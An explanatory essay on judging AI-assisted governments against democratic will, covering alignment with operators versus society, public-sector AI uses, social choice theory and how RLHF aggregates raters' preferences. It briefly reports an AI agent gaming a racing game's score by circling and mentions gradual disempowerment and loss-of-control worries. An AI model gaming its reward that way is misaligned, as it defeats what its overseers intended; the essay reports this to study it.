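# Democratic will as a standard for judging societies run partly by AI

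## What it would mean for an AI-run society to go against its citizens

The will of the people is the idea that a society's citizens collectively want something, which their government can carry out or go against. Political theorists have argued since the eighteenth century over whether such a will exists. The dispute matters in practice now that governments hand parts of their administration and public debate to artificial intelligence (AI), because one way to judge such a society is to compare everything its institutions do, through both people and AI, with what its citizens democratically want. By this standard, a society is misaligned when there is a lasting gap between the two. A brief gap doesn't count, because every government makes some unpopular decisions.

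Suppose a city uses AI systems to run its benefits, planning and public consultations. The benefits office asked for fewer wrong payments, so its system stops a tenant's housing support whenever the paperwork does not match. The planning department asked for quicker decisions, so its system approves every application that meets the written rules, including those from landlords who want to evict tenants in arrears and build expensive flats. The consultation office asked for short summaries, so its system reduces four thousand objections to a line about "mixed views on housing". Each office gets what it asked for, but after six years most of the poorer tenants have left the inner districts, which most residents oppose and no official chose.

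### Serving an operator and serving a society

An auditor who checked the three systems one by one would find each working as ordered. In *Aligned with Whom*, Korinek and Balwit (2022) distinguish two kinds of alignment. An AI system is *directly aligned* when it pursues the goals of its operator (whoever creates, runs and controls it), regardless of the effects on anyone else. It is *socially aligned* when its goals fit the broader goals of society, taking into account everyone it affects.

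Two of their examples show how the terms differ. A developer who wants to avoid racial bias leaves race out of the data for a program that screens job applicants. The program uses names and addresses that correlate with race, so its decisions are still biased, which is not what its operator wanted. In the other example, the owner of a social network builds a recommendation system to keep users engaged, learns that it is polarising them, and changes nothing. This system does what its operator wanted but harms society.

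The city's systems resemble the recommendation system, except that no single system emptied the inner districts. Tenants fell into arrears when their support stopped, planning rules written by humans let the landlords build, and the summaries kept the councillors from noticing. Korinek and Balwit test a single AI system against society's preferences. Testing each of the city's systems alone could miss what they did together, so the test should cover the whole arrangement. Writers on gradual disempowerment, the idea that people could lose influence over their institutions bit by bit as AI takes over the work, worry about gaps of this sort.

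Public work is more complicated because the operator of a government system is itself supposed to serve someone else. Residents elect a council, the council instructs a department, and the department instructs the AI. Engineers mostly work on the last step, where plenty can go wrong. Gabriel (2020), in *Artificial Intelligence, Values, and Alignment*, describes an AI agent that learned to maximise its score in a racing game by driving in circles, never finishing the race. But fixing faults like that would not help the city's tenants, because a benefits system that follows the benefits office's instructions more exactly also reproduces more exactly any gap between what the office wants and what residents want.

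### Where AI already does public work

No government described here has handed over as much to AI as the invented city has. In most of the 2026 cases, software selects, sorts or drafts, and a staff member decides.

Benefits offices use AI to look for mistakes. American states, which face financial penalties if they make too many errors in paying out food stamps, are spending millions of dollars on untested AI to scan applications, according to Marketplace's *States are betting on AI to catch SNAP errors* (2026). Britain's Department for Work and Pensions is testing a machine-learning model that picks Universal Credit claims for review, according to IBTimes UK's *DWP Tests AI To Select Universal Credit Reviews*. Staff decide what happens to each claim, and the department says it uses no AI to refer claims directly for fraud investigation, in a written answer published in UK Parliament's *Social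 Security Benefits* (2026). New Zealand's parliament passed a bill in May that allows automated decisions in more of the straightforward benefit cases, though this is not generative AI, according to the New Zealand Government's *Improving welfare system efficiency* (2026).

Three English councils (Barnet, Camden and Dorset) are testing a prototype AI tool for householder planning applications, such as loft conversions. It triages and summarises the applications and gives the planning officer an initial assessment. According to a UK government press release of June 2026, *AI tool to slash planning decision times*, the aim is to cut the average case from eight weeks to four. If the trials succeed, the government plans to use the tool nationally from 2027, with an officer approving every assessment.

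AI handles the most text in public consultations. The British government says its Consult tool sorted more than 50,000 responses about the water industry into themes in around two hours, for £240, and that experts then spent 22 hours checking the result. *Governments Are Using AI To Draft Legislation* (Stokel-Walker, 2026) relays this account and gives examples from parliaments. The Italian Senate uses AI to group similar amendments, and Brazil's Chamber of Deputies uses it to classify legislative material.

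This shows that governments want AI to do the three jobs in the example, and that the instructions tend to concern speed, cost and error rates. It is not evidence that a society has turned against its citizens.

### Preferences, majorities and legitimacy

The Carnegie Endowment's January 2026 overview of AI and democracy treats collecting preferences as central to democracy. An *individual preference* is one person's ordering of two outcomes, such as preferring A to B. A *ranking* orders all the options on offer from best to worst, perhaps with ties. Gabriel distinguishes between what people instruct, what they intend, what their choices reveal and what they would want under better conditions. These can differ within one person. For example, a resident may tell a pollster that the poorer tenants should stay, and then buy one of the new flats.

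An *aggregation rule* is a method for turning many individual rankings or votes into one collective ranking or choice. Different rules can produce different results from the same preferences. Suppose the city asks what to build on an empty site, and 40 percent of residents put flats first, 35 percent a park and 25 percent a market. If the option with the most first choices wins, the city builds flats, although they lack a *majority*, which is more than half of the votes. If the rule is a run-off between the top two, and everyone who wanted the market prefers a park to flats, the park wins with 60 percent.

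*Responsiveness* is the degree to which policy changes when citizens' preferences change. A city might happen to do what its residents want for years, but it is unresponsive if it carries on unchanged after they come to want something else. *Legitimacy* is what gives an institution the right to make binding decisions, whether or not each decision is good. A resident who loses an argument over the empty site may think the council foolish and still accept that it had the right to decide.

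### Three questions about the standard

To say that the city has gone against its citizens is to compare its conduct with a standard, most obviously a *popular will*. This is a collective preference that is supposed to exist before, and apart from, the procedure used to measure it. Whether the comparison works depends on whether such a will exists, whether it can be known and how it bears on legitimacy.

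**Is there a collective will to compare with?** Korinek and Balwit accept that people disagree too much for a society to rank everything completely and consistently, a difficulty that the economist Kenneth Arrow formalized in a theorem. They therefore use a partial ranking. A society may agree that A is better than B and C but have no settled view between B and C. In their definition, an AI system violates social alignment only when it contradicts the settled part of the ranking. The residents of the city might agree that poorer tenants should be able to stay, but disagree about whether to pay for this with higher taxes, taller buildings or slower permits. The city could then be at fault for losing those tenants, but not for its choice of tax rate.

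It is hard to decide how much agreement counts as settled. Korinek and Balwit start from universal agreement but would accept near-universal agreement, as with the view that saving lives is good. They also expect larger groups to agree on less. But the complaint about the city was that *most* residents oppose what has happened, and if "most" means 60 percent, what happened would probably pass their test. Anyone who wants a bare majority to count needs a reason for treating the preference of 60 percent as the city's preference.

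**Can anyone know the citizens' will independently of the institutions being judged?** In the city, councillors learn what residents think from one of the AI systems they ought to be checking. A real consultation on AI policy in Canada raised a similar problem. The responsible ministry, ISED, received more than 64,600 responses from some 11,300 participants in October 2025 and used four companies' language models to help find common themes (ISED 2026). Its summary did not say how many people were behind each theme. The law professor Michael Geist attacked the result in *An Illusion of Consensus* (Geist 2026). For BetaKit's *We ran the numbers on Canada's AI consultation*, journalists did their own keyword count and found language about economic benefits in 35.6 percent of entries and about harms in 34.6 percent. Readers could not have learned of this near-even split from the official themes.

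The keyword count does not reveal a popular will either. A response containing the word "privacy" may come from someone who wants stricter laws or someone who finds the worry overblown. The participants were also self-selected, and the largest sector listed in ISED's *Engagements on Canada’s next AI strategy* is information technology and cybersecurity, at 35 percent. Still, the ministry had published the full data file, so an outsider could at least check. England's Planning Inspectorate now has a similar requirement. Councils and applicants that use AI to summarise consultation responses must also supply the originals, under its September 2026 guidance, which Haycock (2026) reviews in *AI In Planning Casework*.

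A summary of public comments is not neutral just because the original comments are available. Reboot Democracy's *Democracy's Compression Problem* argues that whoever condenses thousands of comments decides what an institution gets to know. There may be no technically correct way to condense them. *AI archetypes for policy analysis* (Leam, 2026) reports that Aleksei Turobov and Diane Coyle used a model to analyse 63 United Nations texts in four ways and found no technical criterion for choosing among the four methods.

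Errors can also be more common for some groups than for others. The UK Department for Transport has a tool that assigns each response a theme by majority vote among several language models. Computer Weekly's *Department for Transport shows how its AI system avoids bias* cites an Alan Turing Institute report that found the tool systematically less accurate for some demographic groups. Staff review the list of themes, which should prevent a main theme from being missed, but it is less clear that the review corrects the count of who holds which view.

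AI is also changing what people submit to consultations. Thomas reports in *AI-assisted emails to council adding to ‘volume and complexity’ of staff workload* that the leader of Newport City Council in Wales spoke of a 90 percent rise in valid complaints that the council believes people wrote with AI. Some of these people may be getting a hearing for the first time. Haycock sees the same promise in planning, but notes that AI also makes it easy to submit many nearly identical letters. A council that treats the number of letters as a measure of public opinion will then misjudge what its residents think, even if its own software works perfectly.

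**Does a government's legitimacy come from matching the popular will?** People often object to automated decisions for reasons unrelated to what the majority wants. In Australia, an automated tool classifies older people for aged-care funding using data that human assessors collect. The assessors could not override the tool, even when it left someone whose health had worsened with less support. According to iTnews' *Feds move to regulate automated decision-making*, a Senate inquiry heard of 834 requests for internal review, and the Senate passed a bill to restore the assessors' judgment, but the bill had yet to pass the lower house. The objection was about who decides and who can correct mistakes, so it would have been just as strong if most Australians had liked the tool.

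The city is the opposite case. Suppose its council passed every planning rule by a proper vote after a fair election. Some people would say that the residents may regret the results but have no grounds for complaint, while others would say that six years of unwanted results are grounds enough. Gabriel adds that we should not rely wholly on what people want, because they can be mistaken, and so a record of their choices does not establish what anyone ought to do. He looks for fair principles that people with different moral beliefs could endorse on reflection.

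### Five views of democracy

The American political scientist William Riker used the term *populist view*, which for him did not mean a style of politics, for the view that voting reveals the popular will and that government should carry it out. People who hold this view answer yes to the questions of existence, knowledge and legitimacy, and for them the city's only fault is that the residents wanted one thing and got another. Riker himself held what he called the *liberal view*, that voting only lets citizens remove officials and reveals no popular will. On his view, no popular will exists for government to know or match, so the city should be judged by whether its residents can still vote the council out.

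*Proceduralism* is the view that decisions are legitimate because of how institutions make them, not because they match a prior will. Proceduralists can leave open whether such a will exists or can be known, because they deny that matching it makes a decision legitimate. They would want to know who can inspect the benefits system and appeal against it. On the *deliberative view*, a public will worth following forms only as citizens discuss an issue and give each other reasons. This changes the answer to whether the will can be known, because nobody can identify it before the discussion or apart from the institutions that host it. A tool that condenses four thousand objections therefore interferes with the will as well as misreporting it.

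The remaining view treats a majority vote as a way of finding the right answer to a question that has one, as a large jury might. Unlike the populist view, it holds that the majority deserves to be followed because, and only as far as, it is likely to be correct. Someone who holds this view would need to know whether the residents were right about housing before calling the gap between them and their city a failure.

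## The view that the people have a will and government should carry it out

People who hold the populist view start from the idea that citizens govern themselves only when they obey rules they chose together, not rules that others made. On this view, the residents of the city have lost self-government as well as affordable homes, to the extent that their institutions went against them, even though no official intended it.

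Riker, who rejected this view, wrote that if voting reveals no popular will, the people "cannot utter the law that makes them free". The economist Bryan Caplan quotes the line in *Riker and the Mathematician's Fallacy* and replies that ordinary evidence often shows what people want, though not with certainty. His best guess is that Social Security, the American state pension, is extremely popular, though he wishes it weren't. A populist can cite cases like this one, where even an opponent of the policy thinks the public wants it.

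This view needs an account of what a collective will is and a reason to think that votes can reveal it. Its holders usually take the account from Rousseau and the reason from a theorem about majority rule, although the two do not fit together perfectly.

### Rousseau's general will

In the chapter of *The Social Contract* (1762) titled *Whether the General Will Is Fallible*, the Genevan philosopher Jean-Jacques Rousseau distinguishes two things that both sound like the will of the people. The *general will* considers only the common interest, while the *will of all* is a sum of private wills. He says the general will is what remains of that sum after taking away the pluses and minuses that cancel one another.

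Suppose three streets of equal size lie beside a river that floods. Residents of all three want a flood barrier, but those on each street would also like £200 taken off their street's share of the bill and £100 added to the share of each of the other two. Adding these demands together takes £200 off each street's share and puts £200 back on, so the private demands cancel and leave only the shared demand for a barrier.

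Now suppose the first two streets make a deal to push the cost onto the third. Each asks for £100 off both of their shares and £200 more on the third street's, while the third street repeats its old demand. The demands now add up to £100 off for each of the first two streets and £200 extra for the third. Two of the three streets would vote for that, but it is a private bargain and not part of the common interest.

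Rousseau holds that the general will is always right but that the people are often deceived about their own good, so the general will is not simply whatever most people vote for. University of Waterloo's *The will of all*, a lecture on the book, interprets the general will as a fact about the common interest, which most people may or may not know. In a later chapter, Rousseau says that a man who sells his vote still has the general will in him and is only evading it.

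The idea that the general will can differ from the vote helps the populist explain how a government could follow the latest vote and still go against its people, for instance because they relied on a misleading summary when voting. But if the two can differ, no poll can establish what the general will is, so anyone who claims to know the common interest can claim to speak for the people against their own votes. Populists in Riker's sense avoid this danger by defining the people's will as what citizens actually express, but they must then explain why the majority's wishes should count as everyone's.

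### Why a majority might speak for everyone

The best formal answer covers choices between two options. May (1952), in *A Set of Independent Necessary and Sufficient Conditions for Simple Majority Decision*, proved that majority rule is the only aggregation rule that meets a short list of conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Social Choice Theory* sets them out:

- *Universal domain*: the rule gives a result for every possible combination of votes.
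- *Anonymity*: the rule treats voters equally, so the result stays the same if two voters swap ballots.
- *Neutrality*: the rule treats options equally, so if every voter switches sides, the result switches too.
- *Positive responsiveness*: if some voters move towards an option that was winning or tied, and nobody moves away from it, that option wins.

Even with three voters and two options, only one of the 6,561 possible rules meets all the conditions. There are 6,561 because the votes can form eight patterns, and a rule can assign each pattern a win for either option or a tie.

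*An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* (2023) sketches the proof, which is short. Suppose, for example, that 60 of 100 residents prefer a park to flats, and the rule fails to choose the park. Anonymity means it does not matter which 60 they are. Neutrality means the rule must also fail to choose flats when 60 prefer flats, so a park with 40 votes at least ties. If 20 residents then switch from flats to the park, the park has 60 votes again, and a responsive rule must choose it, which contradicts the starting assumption. When the vote is 50 to 50, anonymity and neutrality together require a tie.

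Other rules each break at least one condition. Giving landlords extra votes breaks anonymity. Requiring two-thirds to change a policy breaks neutrality, because it favours the existing policy. That bias may be justified, as when a jury presumes innocence. Requiring two-thirds for *either* option to win breaks positive responsiveness, because a rise in support from 50% to 60% doesn't change the result.

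This gives the populist a reason to call the preference of 60 percent the city's preference. Any other way of deriving a single preference from those votes would favour some residents or one option, or ignore a change of mind. The argument is good, but it does not show that a collective preference existed before anyone voted. A proceduralist could accept every step and conclude only that majority rule is a fair way to decide.

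Anonymity also leaves out how much each person stands to lose. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, majority rule gives each voter the best chance of a result she likes if everyone is equally likely to want either option and has the same amount at stake. Brighouse and Fleurbaey showed that when the stakes differ, the total benefit is highest if votes are weighted by stake. *AI Alignment Breaks at the Edge* (Bao, Huang and colleagues, 2026) includes such a case among its test prompts for AI models. In an invented city, 85 percent of residents support replacing quiet park space with an amphitheatre, while elderly and mobility-impaired residents report that it could exclude them. Under the paper's scoring, a good answer acknowledges the majority but does not treat it as an absolute mandate.

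A populist doesn't have to build the amphitheatre exactly as designed. She can ask whether the same 85 percent would also support accessible paths and a quiet zone, and quite possibly they would. But if they refuse, under her view the minority has no further claim, which many people will find hard to accept.

The theorem also doesn't address who reduced the choice to two options. With three or more, majorities can prefer A to B, B to C, and C to A, and attempts to extend May's result lead to different rules. *A Conditional Defense of Plurality Rule* (2006) extends his conditions to many options and uses them to defend plurality rule, which picks the option with the most first choices. *An extension of May's Theorem to three alternatives* instead arrives at minimax, which picks the option whose worst head-to-head defeat is smallest. For the city's empty site, plurality rule picks flats, with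 40 percent of first choices. Minimax picks the park if most residents also prefer it to the market, because the park then loses to neither rival.

### A standard made only of what people agree on

Korinek and Balwit avoid much of this trouble because, in practice, they test an AI system only against the settled part of society's ranking of options, which they call a *partial ordering*. In their ideal, society would rank every option and operate the AI itself.

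Suppose the benefits system in the city has stopped a tenant's rent support by mistake, and she is in arrears. The city could do one of four things:

- *Restore* her support and clear the arrears.
- *Lend* her the money.
- *Move* her to a cheaper home nearby.
- *Evict* her.

Suppose a survey finds the following levels of agreement, and the city counts a comparison as settled when at least 90 percent agree.

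| Comparison | Residents who agree | Settled? |
|---|---|---|
| Restore is better than lend | 95% | Yes |
| Restore is better than move | 96% | Yes |
| Restore is better than evict | 98% | Yes |
| Lend is better than evict | 93% | Yes |
| Move is better than evict | 92% | Yes |
| Lend is better than move | 52% | No |

Restoring her support ranks first and eviction last, with lending her money and moving her between them in no settled order. A system violates social alignment if it evicts her when any other option is available, or lends her money when it could have restored her support. If it can't restore her support, it may either lend her money or move her. A populist who counts bare majorities would instead require the loan, since 52 percent prefer it.

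The result depends heavily on the 90 percent threshold. If the city required everyone to agree, none of these comparisons would count and the system could evict her without violating anything. If a bare majority were enough, all six would count and the ranking would be complete, but in other cases a bare majority can produce a circle. At 90 percent, a circle among four options is impossible, because each resident's ranking can fit at most three of the circle's four links, so at least one link must have the support of 75 percent or fewer. The 90 percent standard therefore avoids contradiction in a case like this, but it leaves close questions undecided.

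When the ordering has a gap, the operator is only sometimes free to choose. Korinek and Balwit point out that people sometimes agree to leave a choice to the operator, as with the design of a new product. Other choices will be contentious whatever anyone does, and settling them is the job of governance. The benefits office should not let its software decide between loans and moves just because residents are divided. Korinek and Balwit also see rights as a common way to write down the part of the ordering that people agree on. The European Union's data protection law, for example, gives people certain entitlements and leaves much else open.

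They also warn against skipping the political process. Suppose a perfectly altruistic operator sets an AI system to do what society wants. If he has misread society's preferences, or they later change, he becomes a dictator despite his good intentions, and there is no democratic process to correct him. So even an accurate record of what people want doesn't replace continuing to ask them.

### The will of humanity

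Some proposals apply the populist view to the whole world. Konya, Turan and colleagues (2023), in *Deliberative Technology for Alignment*, want governments, companies and the most powerful AI systems to align the future with "the will of humanity". They argue that humanity should choose its own future, and that giving powerful systems any other target risks taking that choice away from it.

Following Thomas Hobbes, they define a person's will as the preference that she reaches after deliberating and that determines what she does, and they extend it to all possible futures. The will of humanity is the set of everyone's individual wills. So that a computer can store it, they propose a *will matrix*, a table with a row for each person and a column for each item that describes some feature of a possible future. Each entry records how well the item fits that person's will. The estimate of how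 well a whole future suits her is the sum of her entries, each multiplied by how far that future contains the item. If her entries are 1 for a flood barrier and −0.5 for higher taxes, then a future with the full barrier (1) and moderately higher taxes (0.6) scores 1 − 0.3, or 0.7.

The table is too large to fill in by asking people. Konya and colleagues imagine that every human contributes one item and then judges items all day, every day, at ten seconds each. After a year, humanity would have covered 0.04 percent of the table, and finishing it would take more than 30 lifetimes. Software therefore has to guess most of the entries. Remesh, a platform that the United Nations uses in peacebuilding (and Konya's employer), infers how participants would have voted on statements they never saw. *AI-Enhanced Deliberative Democracy and the Future of the Collective Will* (2025) gives its reported accuracy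 as 75 to 80 percent, and at that rate a fifth to a quarter of the inferred votes are wrong. Random errors may matter little in a large total, but errors concentrated in one group would misrepresent that group.

Even a complete table would not yield a decision. Konya and colleagues say that moving from many wills to one choice requires an aggregation function, and they take no firm position on which is right. In Rousseau's terms, they have a detailed plan for recording the will of all but no agreed way to derive the general will from it. An older proposal by the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky, *coherent extrapolated volition*, is closer to Rousseau's idea. Korinek and Balwit quote its target as "our wish if we knew more, thought faster". This standard would exclude people's mistakes, but someone would have to work out what people would have wished, and nobody could check the answer against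 a vote.

Work from 2026 shows the same split. *Reframing AI Loss of Control* (2026) applies the idea of a popular will to humanity as a whole. It describes humanity's highest goals as the net effect of billions of people arguing, persuading and imitating one another, with no parliament in charge. It warns that because AI systems now filter which ideas reach people, these goals could drift from those that humanity "on aggregate, would actually choose". This assumes there is something humanity would choose on aggregate, which Riker denied. *Position* (2026), whose full title calls for aligning AI to "our aspirations, not our flaws", would instead use what people want on reflection, such as AI that is accurate rather than flattering. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) treats an AI system as itself a social choice function, in effect an aggregation rule, and examines where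 in its development collective decisions arise, which at least makes the missing aggregation step explicit.

### Measuring the gap between policy and opinion

Populists can compare what people told pollsters about a single proposal with what the government did, so they don't need the whole will matrix to make a complaint. The best-known large-scale study of this kind is Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page's 2014 article *Testing Theories of American Politics*.

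Gilens and Page collected 1,779 survey questions from 1981 to 2002, each asking Americans whether they favoured a proposed change in national policy. For each question, they estimated support among people at the middle of the income distribution and among people at the 90th percentile, whom they used as a proxy for economic elites. They also scored how strongly major interest groups supported or opposed the change. They then checked whether the government adopted the change within four years, and used a regression to estimate how strongly each group's views predicted the outcome, holding the other groups' views constant.

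The views of middle-income citizens predicted policy when considered alone, but their estimated effect fell almost to zero once the analysis included the views of the affluent and of interest groups. A change passed about 18 percent of the time when only one in five affluent people favoured it, and about 45 percent of the time when four in five did. The American system also made any change difficult. Even when 80 percent of the public wanted a change, it happened only about 43 percent of the time.

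The two income groups mostly wanted the same things, which weakens the conclusion newspapers drew from these results, that America was an oligarchy. J. Alexander Branham, Stuart Soroka and Christopher Wlezien reanalysed the data and found that majorities of the rich and the middle disagreed on only 185 of the 1,779 questions. On those, the rich got their way 53 percent of the time and the middle 47 percent. Omar Bashir argued that the regression was prone to underestimating the influence of middle-income citizens by a wide margin. Peter Enns added that even where levels of support differed, the two groups tended to favour the same policies most strongly, so a government that followed one group would often do roughly what the other wanted.

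Gilens and Page anticipated part of this reply. If ordinary citizens get what they want only when richer people want it too, they are lucky rather than influential, and may lose out when the two groups disagree. The 185 disputed questions are the best test of this, and on those the rich have a small advantage. Still, Lea Elsässer and Armin Schäfer's 2023 review, *Political Inequality in Rich Democracies*, found that studies in a growing number of countries show policy favouring the better-off, though researchers agree less about why.

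This debate gives the populist view some support. The critics defend American democracy partly by showing that majorities of different income groups usually want the same thing, and a popular will is easiest to believe in where that is true. But the surveys compare one proposal at a time with the status quo, and majority rule works best when there are only two options. The surveys don't show whether the same citizens would have a consistent preference among five rival housing plans.

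The city could use the same method. Every year, an independent pollster, not the consultation office, would ask residents about specific housing proposals and record their incomes. Researchers would then check which proposals took effect within four years. If the link between opinion and policy weakened after the city adopted the AI systems, and stayed weak, residents would have evidence of a lasting gap between the two. To find out whether the systems had caused it, researchers would still have to compare the city with similar places that had not adopted them.

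## The view that there is no popular will to follow

In *Liberalism Against Populism* (1982), Riker argued that when people choose among three or more options, such as rival housing plans, the outcome depends on the voting rule and the order of the votes as well as on what they want. He concluded that nobody can treat the outcome as the will of the people. His argument relied on a puzzle the Marquis de Condorcet published in 1785 and a theorem Kenneth Arrow published in 1951.

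### A majority that goes in a circle

Suppose three members of the city's planning committee must choose between flats, a park and a market for the empty site. They rank the options like this:

| Member | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Amir | Flats | Park | Market |
| Beth | Park | Market | Flats |
| Carol | Market | Flats | Park |

Amir and Carol prefer flats to a park, Amir and Beth prefer a park to a market, and Beth and Carol prefer a market to flats. Each preference has a two-to-one majority, but together they form a circle, called a *majority cycle*. There is no *Condorcet winner*, an option that beats every other in one-to-one majority votes. Whatever the committee builds, two of its three members would have preferred something else.

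Each committee member ranks the options consistently, and the inconsistency appears only in the combined ranking. This is a problem for a populist who defines the people's will as what the majority prefers. A council that tried to carry out this will would replace the flats with a market, the market with a park and the park with flats, and then repeat the cycle.

### Arrow's theorem

Perhaps the fault lies with majority voting, and a better aggregation rule would give a consistent answer. Arrow asked which rules could turn people's individual rankings into one ranking for the whole society while meeting some modest conditions. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Arrow’s Theorem* (2014) sets out five:

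- *Unrestricted domain*: the rule works whatever rankings people happen to have.
- *Social ordering*: the result is always a ranking from best to worst, perhaps with ties, and never a circle.
- *Weak Pareto*: if everyone prefers one option to another, so does society.
- *Independence of irrelevant alternatives*: society's ranking of two options depends only on how people rank those two, not on what they think of a third.
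- *Non-dictatorship*: there is no one person whose preferences always become society's preferences, whatever everyone else wants.

Arrow proved that no rule meets all five conditions when there are three or more options. One common proof shows that any rule meeting the first four must have a dictator. A group is *decisive* if society prefers one option to another whenever every member of the group does, whatever anyone else prefers. A dictator is a decisive group with one member.

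1. **Everyone together is decisive.** This is the weak Pareto condition.
2. **Power over one pair of options spreads to every pair.** Suppose a group can get society to rank flats above a park even when everyone outside the group disagrees. Now let the group's members rank flats first, the park second and the market third, while everyone else puts the park first and ranks the other two however they like. Society ranks flats above the park, because the group gets its way, and the park above the market, because everyone does. To avoid a circle, it must also rank flats above the market. By independence, this can depend only on how people rank flats and the market, and outsiders could rank those two either way. The group therefore also gets its way on flats over the market. Similar arguments cover every other pair.
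3. **A decisive group can always shrink.** Split a decisive group of two or more people into a red team and a blue team. Give the red team Amir's ranking, the blue team Beth's, and everyone else Carol's. Both teams prefer the park to the market, so society does too. If society ranks flats at least as high as the park, it must rank flats above the market, although only the red team wants that. The red team is then decisive, by the second step. If society instead ranks the park above flats, only the blue team wants that, so the blue team is decisive.
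4. **Repeat until one person is left.** That person is a dictator, which the fifth condition forbids.

The third step uses the planning committee's three rankings again. Majority voting produces a cycle from these rankings, and any rule that avoids cycles while meeting the other three conditions has a dictator.

Every condition is necessary for the proof. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's entry on social choice describes rules that become possible when one of them goes:

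| Condition given up | A rule that meets the other four |
|---|---|
| Unrestricted domain | Majority voting, if people's rankings follow a pattern that prevents cycles |
| Social ordering | Majority voting, with cycles, or a rule that counts only unanimous preferences, with gaps |
| Weak Pareto | A ranking fixed in advance, whatever people want |
| Independence | The Borda count, which gives options points for their place in each ranking |
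| Non-dictatorship | One person's ranking |

In its strictest form, Korinek and Balwit's partial ordering counts only unanimous preferences. The economist James Buchanan attacked the ordering condition more directly, arguing that a society is not a person and shouldn't be expected to have consistent preferences. That is a fair reply to Arrow, but it doesn't help a populist, who needs a will that a government can carry out. Populists might do better to give up the independence condition, which most familiar ways of voting on three or more options already violate.

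### The same votes with different winners

Suppose seven voters rank three options, *a*, *b* and *c*:

| Number of voters | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | a | b | c |
| 2 | b | c | a |
| 1 | c | b | a |

Plurality rule picks *a*, which has four first choices. The Borda count gives an option two points for each first place, one for each second place and none for third. *a* gets 8 points from its four first places. *b* gets 9, with 4 from its second places among the first four voters, 4 from its two first places and 1 from the last voter. *c* gets 4. The Borda count therefore picks *b*, although *a* is the Condorcet winner, beating each of the others by four votes to three.

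There is no cycle here, and there are good arguments for both winners. A majority puts *a* first, but three of the seven voters put *a* last, and nobody puts *b* last. However, the case for *b* depends on *c* being on the ballot. Without *c*, the same voters give *a* four points and *b* three, though nobody has changed their mind about *a* and *b*. This breaks independence and gives some power to whoever decides which options people can vote on.

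Dowding (2006), in *Can Populism Be Defended?*, shows how someone could use that power. He adapts an example from Gerry Mackie, a political theorist who defends both the Borda count and the idea of a popular will. Five people from a business school and four teetotal theologians must choose one drink for a reception. The business people rank beer first and coffee second, while the theologians rank coffee first and beer last. Beer beats coffee five to four in a straight vote. With six drinks on the list, however, the Borda count picks coffee by 40 points to 25, apparently because it reflects how much the theologians dislike beer.

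The organiser then adds wine, gin, whisky and vodka to the list. The business people rank all four above coffee, and the theologians rank all four below beer. Beer now wins by 61 points to 56, which leaves the theologians with nothing to drink. They dislike beer as much as before, but a Borda score depends on how many options lie between two drinks, not on how strongly anyone feels. If the theologians pretend to like beer least of all, coffee wins again by 56 points to 45.

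Dowding concludes that the theologians need special rights, because no way of counting ranked votes would reliably protect them. This seems right, and it would also apply to the elderly residents who could lose their quiet park to an amphitheatre. Someone can defend the residents' claim without showing that it is part of what the people want.

### Riker's two arguments

Riker's argument about voting rules starts from examples like these. If the same seven people can choose either *a* or *b*, depending on a rule they never voted on, the winner isn't simply what they want. *Empirical social choice* (Kurrild-Klitgaard, 2014) quotes Riker's version of the point, that even Zeus, knowing every voter's true tastes, could not predict the outcome without also knowing the voting method. Riker also described a real case in which scientists ranked possible trajectories for a spacecraft. Two of four methods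 for combining their rankings picked one set of trajectories and the other two picked another, while plurality rule would have picked a third.

In many other choices, one option is so popular that it would win under any sensible rule. Riker replied that we usually can't tell which choices these are. People may also vote strategically, as the theologians did, so the ballots may not show what they want. But doubt about some results doesn't justify doubt about all of them. Dowding compares doubting them all to concluding that he can never be sure what his wife has said because he misheard her just now. A pollster could ask people for full rankings and check whether the main rules pick the same winner. When they do, Riker's argument about rules gives little reason to deny that the winner is what people want.

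His argument about agendas concerns cycles. Suppose that, in votes between two options, the planning committee would choose the park over the market, the market over flats, and flats over the park. The chair holds a vote between two of them and then puts the winner against the third. If the park faces the market first, the park wins but then loses to flats. Whichever option the chair saves for last wins, even if all the members vote honestly.

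With more options, an agenda can lead to places that hardly anyone would choose. Suppose three streets with equal numbers of voters must divide a £300,000 grant, and a chair from the first street proposes a series of changes:

| Proposal | First street | Second street | Third street | Streets that prefer it to the one before |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Starting point | £100,000 | £100,000 | £100,000 | – |
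| First change | £105,000 | £145,000 | £50,000 | First and second |
| Second change | £200,000 | £5,000 | £95,000 | First and third |
| Third change | £280,000 | £10,000 | £10,000 | First and second |

Every change has a two-thirds majority, and the first street ends up with nearly all the money. Two-thirds of the voters would now prefer to go back to the equal split, but they can't if the chair ends the meeting.

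In 1976, the political scientist Richard McKelvey proved something similar for policies in general. Suppose policies differ in at least two ways, such as how much to spend and where to build, and each voter prefers policies closer to her own ideal. Unless one policy beats all the others, which requires an unusually even balance of ideals, a series of majority votes can lead from any policy to any other. McKelvey proved only that such a path exists, and voters may not follow it. Residents of the second street could see where the chair was heading and refuse the first change, and most councils have rules about who can propose what. Dowding reports that some members of Riker's own school thought he had exaggerated the instability.

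Another good objection from Mackie is that a chair can't rig an agenda without knowing roughly what the members want. If agendas are easy to rig, preferences can't be as hard to discover as Riker claimed. Riker's argument also depends on cycles being common, which most of his critics dispute, as Ingham (2013) notes.

The argument still matters for the invented city. If the city's consultation software reduced residents' proposals to a shortlist and chose the order in which councillors considered them, it would do part of the chair's job. When majority preferences formed a cycle, the software could then determine which proposal won without anyone intending it, and the councillors would see only an ordinary majority for the winner.

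### Training an AI model on everyone's feedback

AI companies face a similar problem when they train a model on the preferences of many people. In *reinforcement learning from human feedback*, people compare a model's answers, and developers use the comparisons to build a second model that predicts which answers people will prefer. They then train the main model to produce answers that this second model scores highly. When the raters disagree, the process applies some rule for aggregating their preferences, even if nobody at the company chose one.

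In *AI Alignment and Social Choice*, Mishra (2023) applies Arrow's theorem by treating the raters as voters and the answers as options. He concludes that there is no unique voting rule for training a model democratically. In his example, 30 percent of raters rank three answers in the order 1, 2, 3. Another 45 percent rank them 2, 3, 1, and the remaining 25 percent rank them 3, 1, 2. Plurality rule picks answer 2. A run-off that first eliminates the answer with the fewest first choices picks answer 1, with 55 percent of the vote. (Mishra says that plurality rule picks answer 1, but his figures don't support this.) The rankings form a cycle, so whichever answer a company trains the model to give, most raters would prefer a different one.

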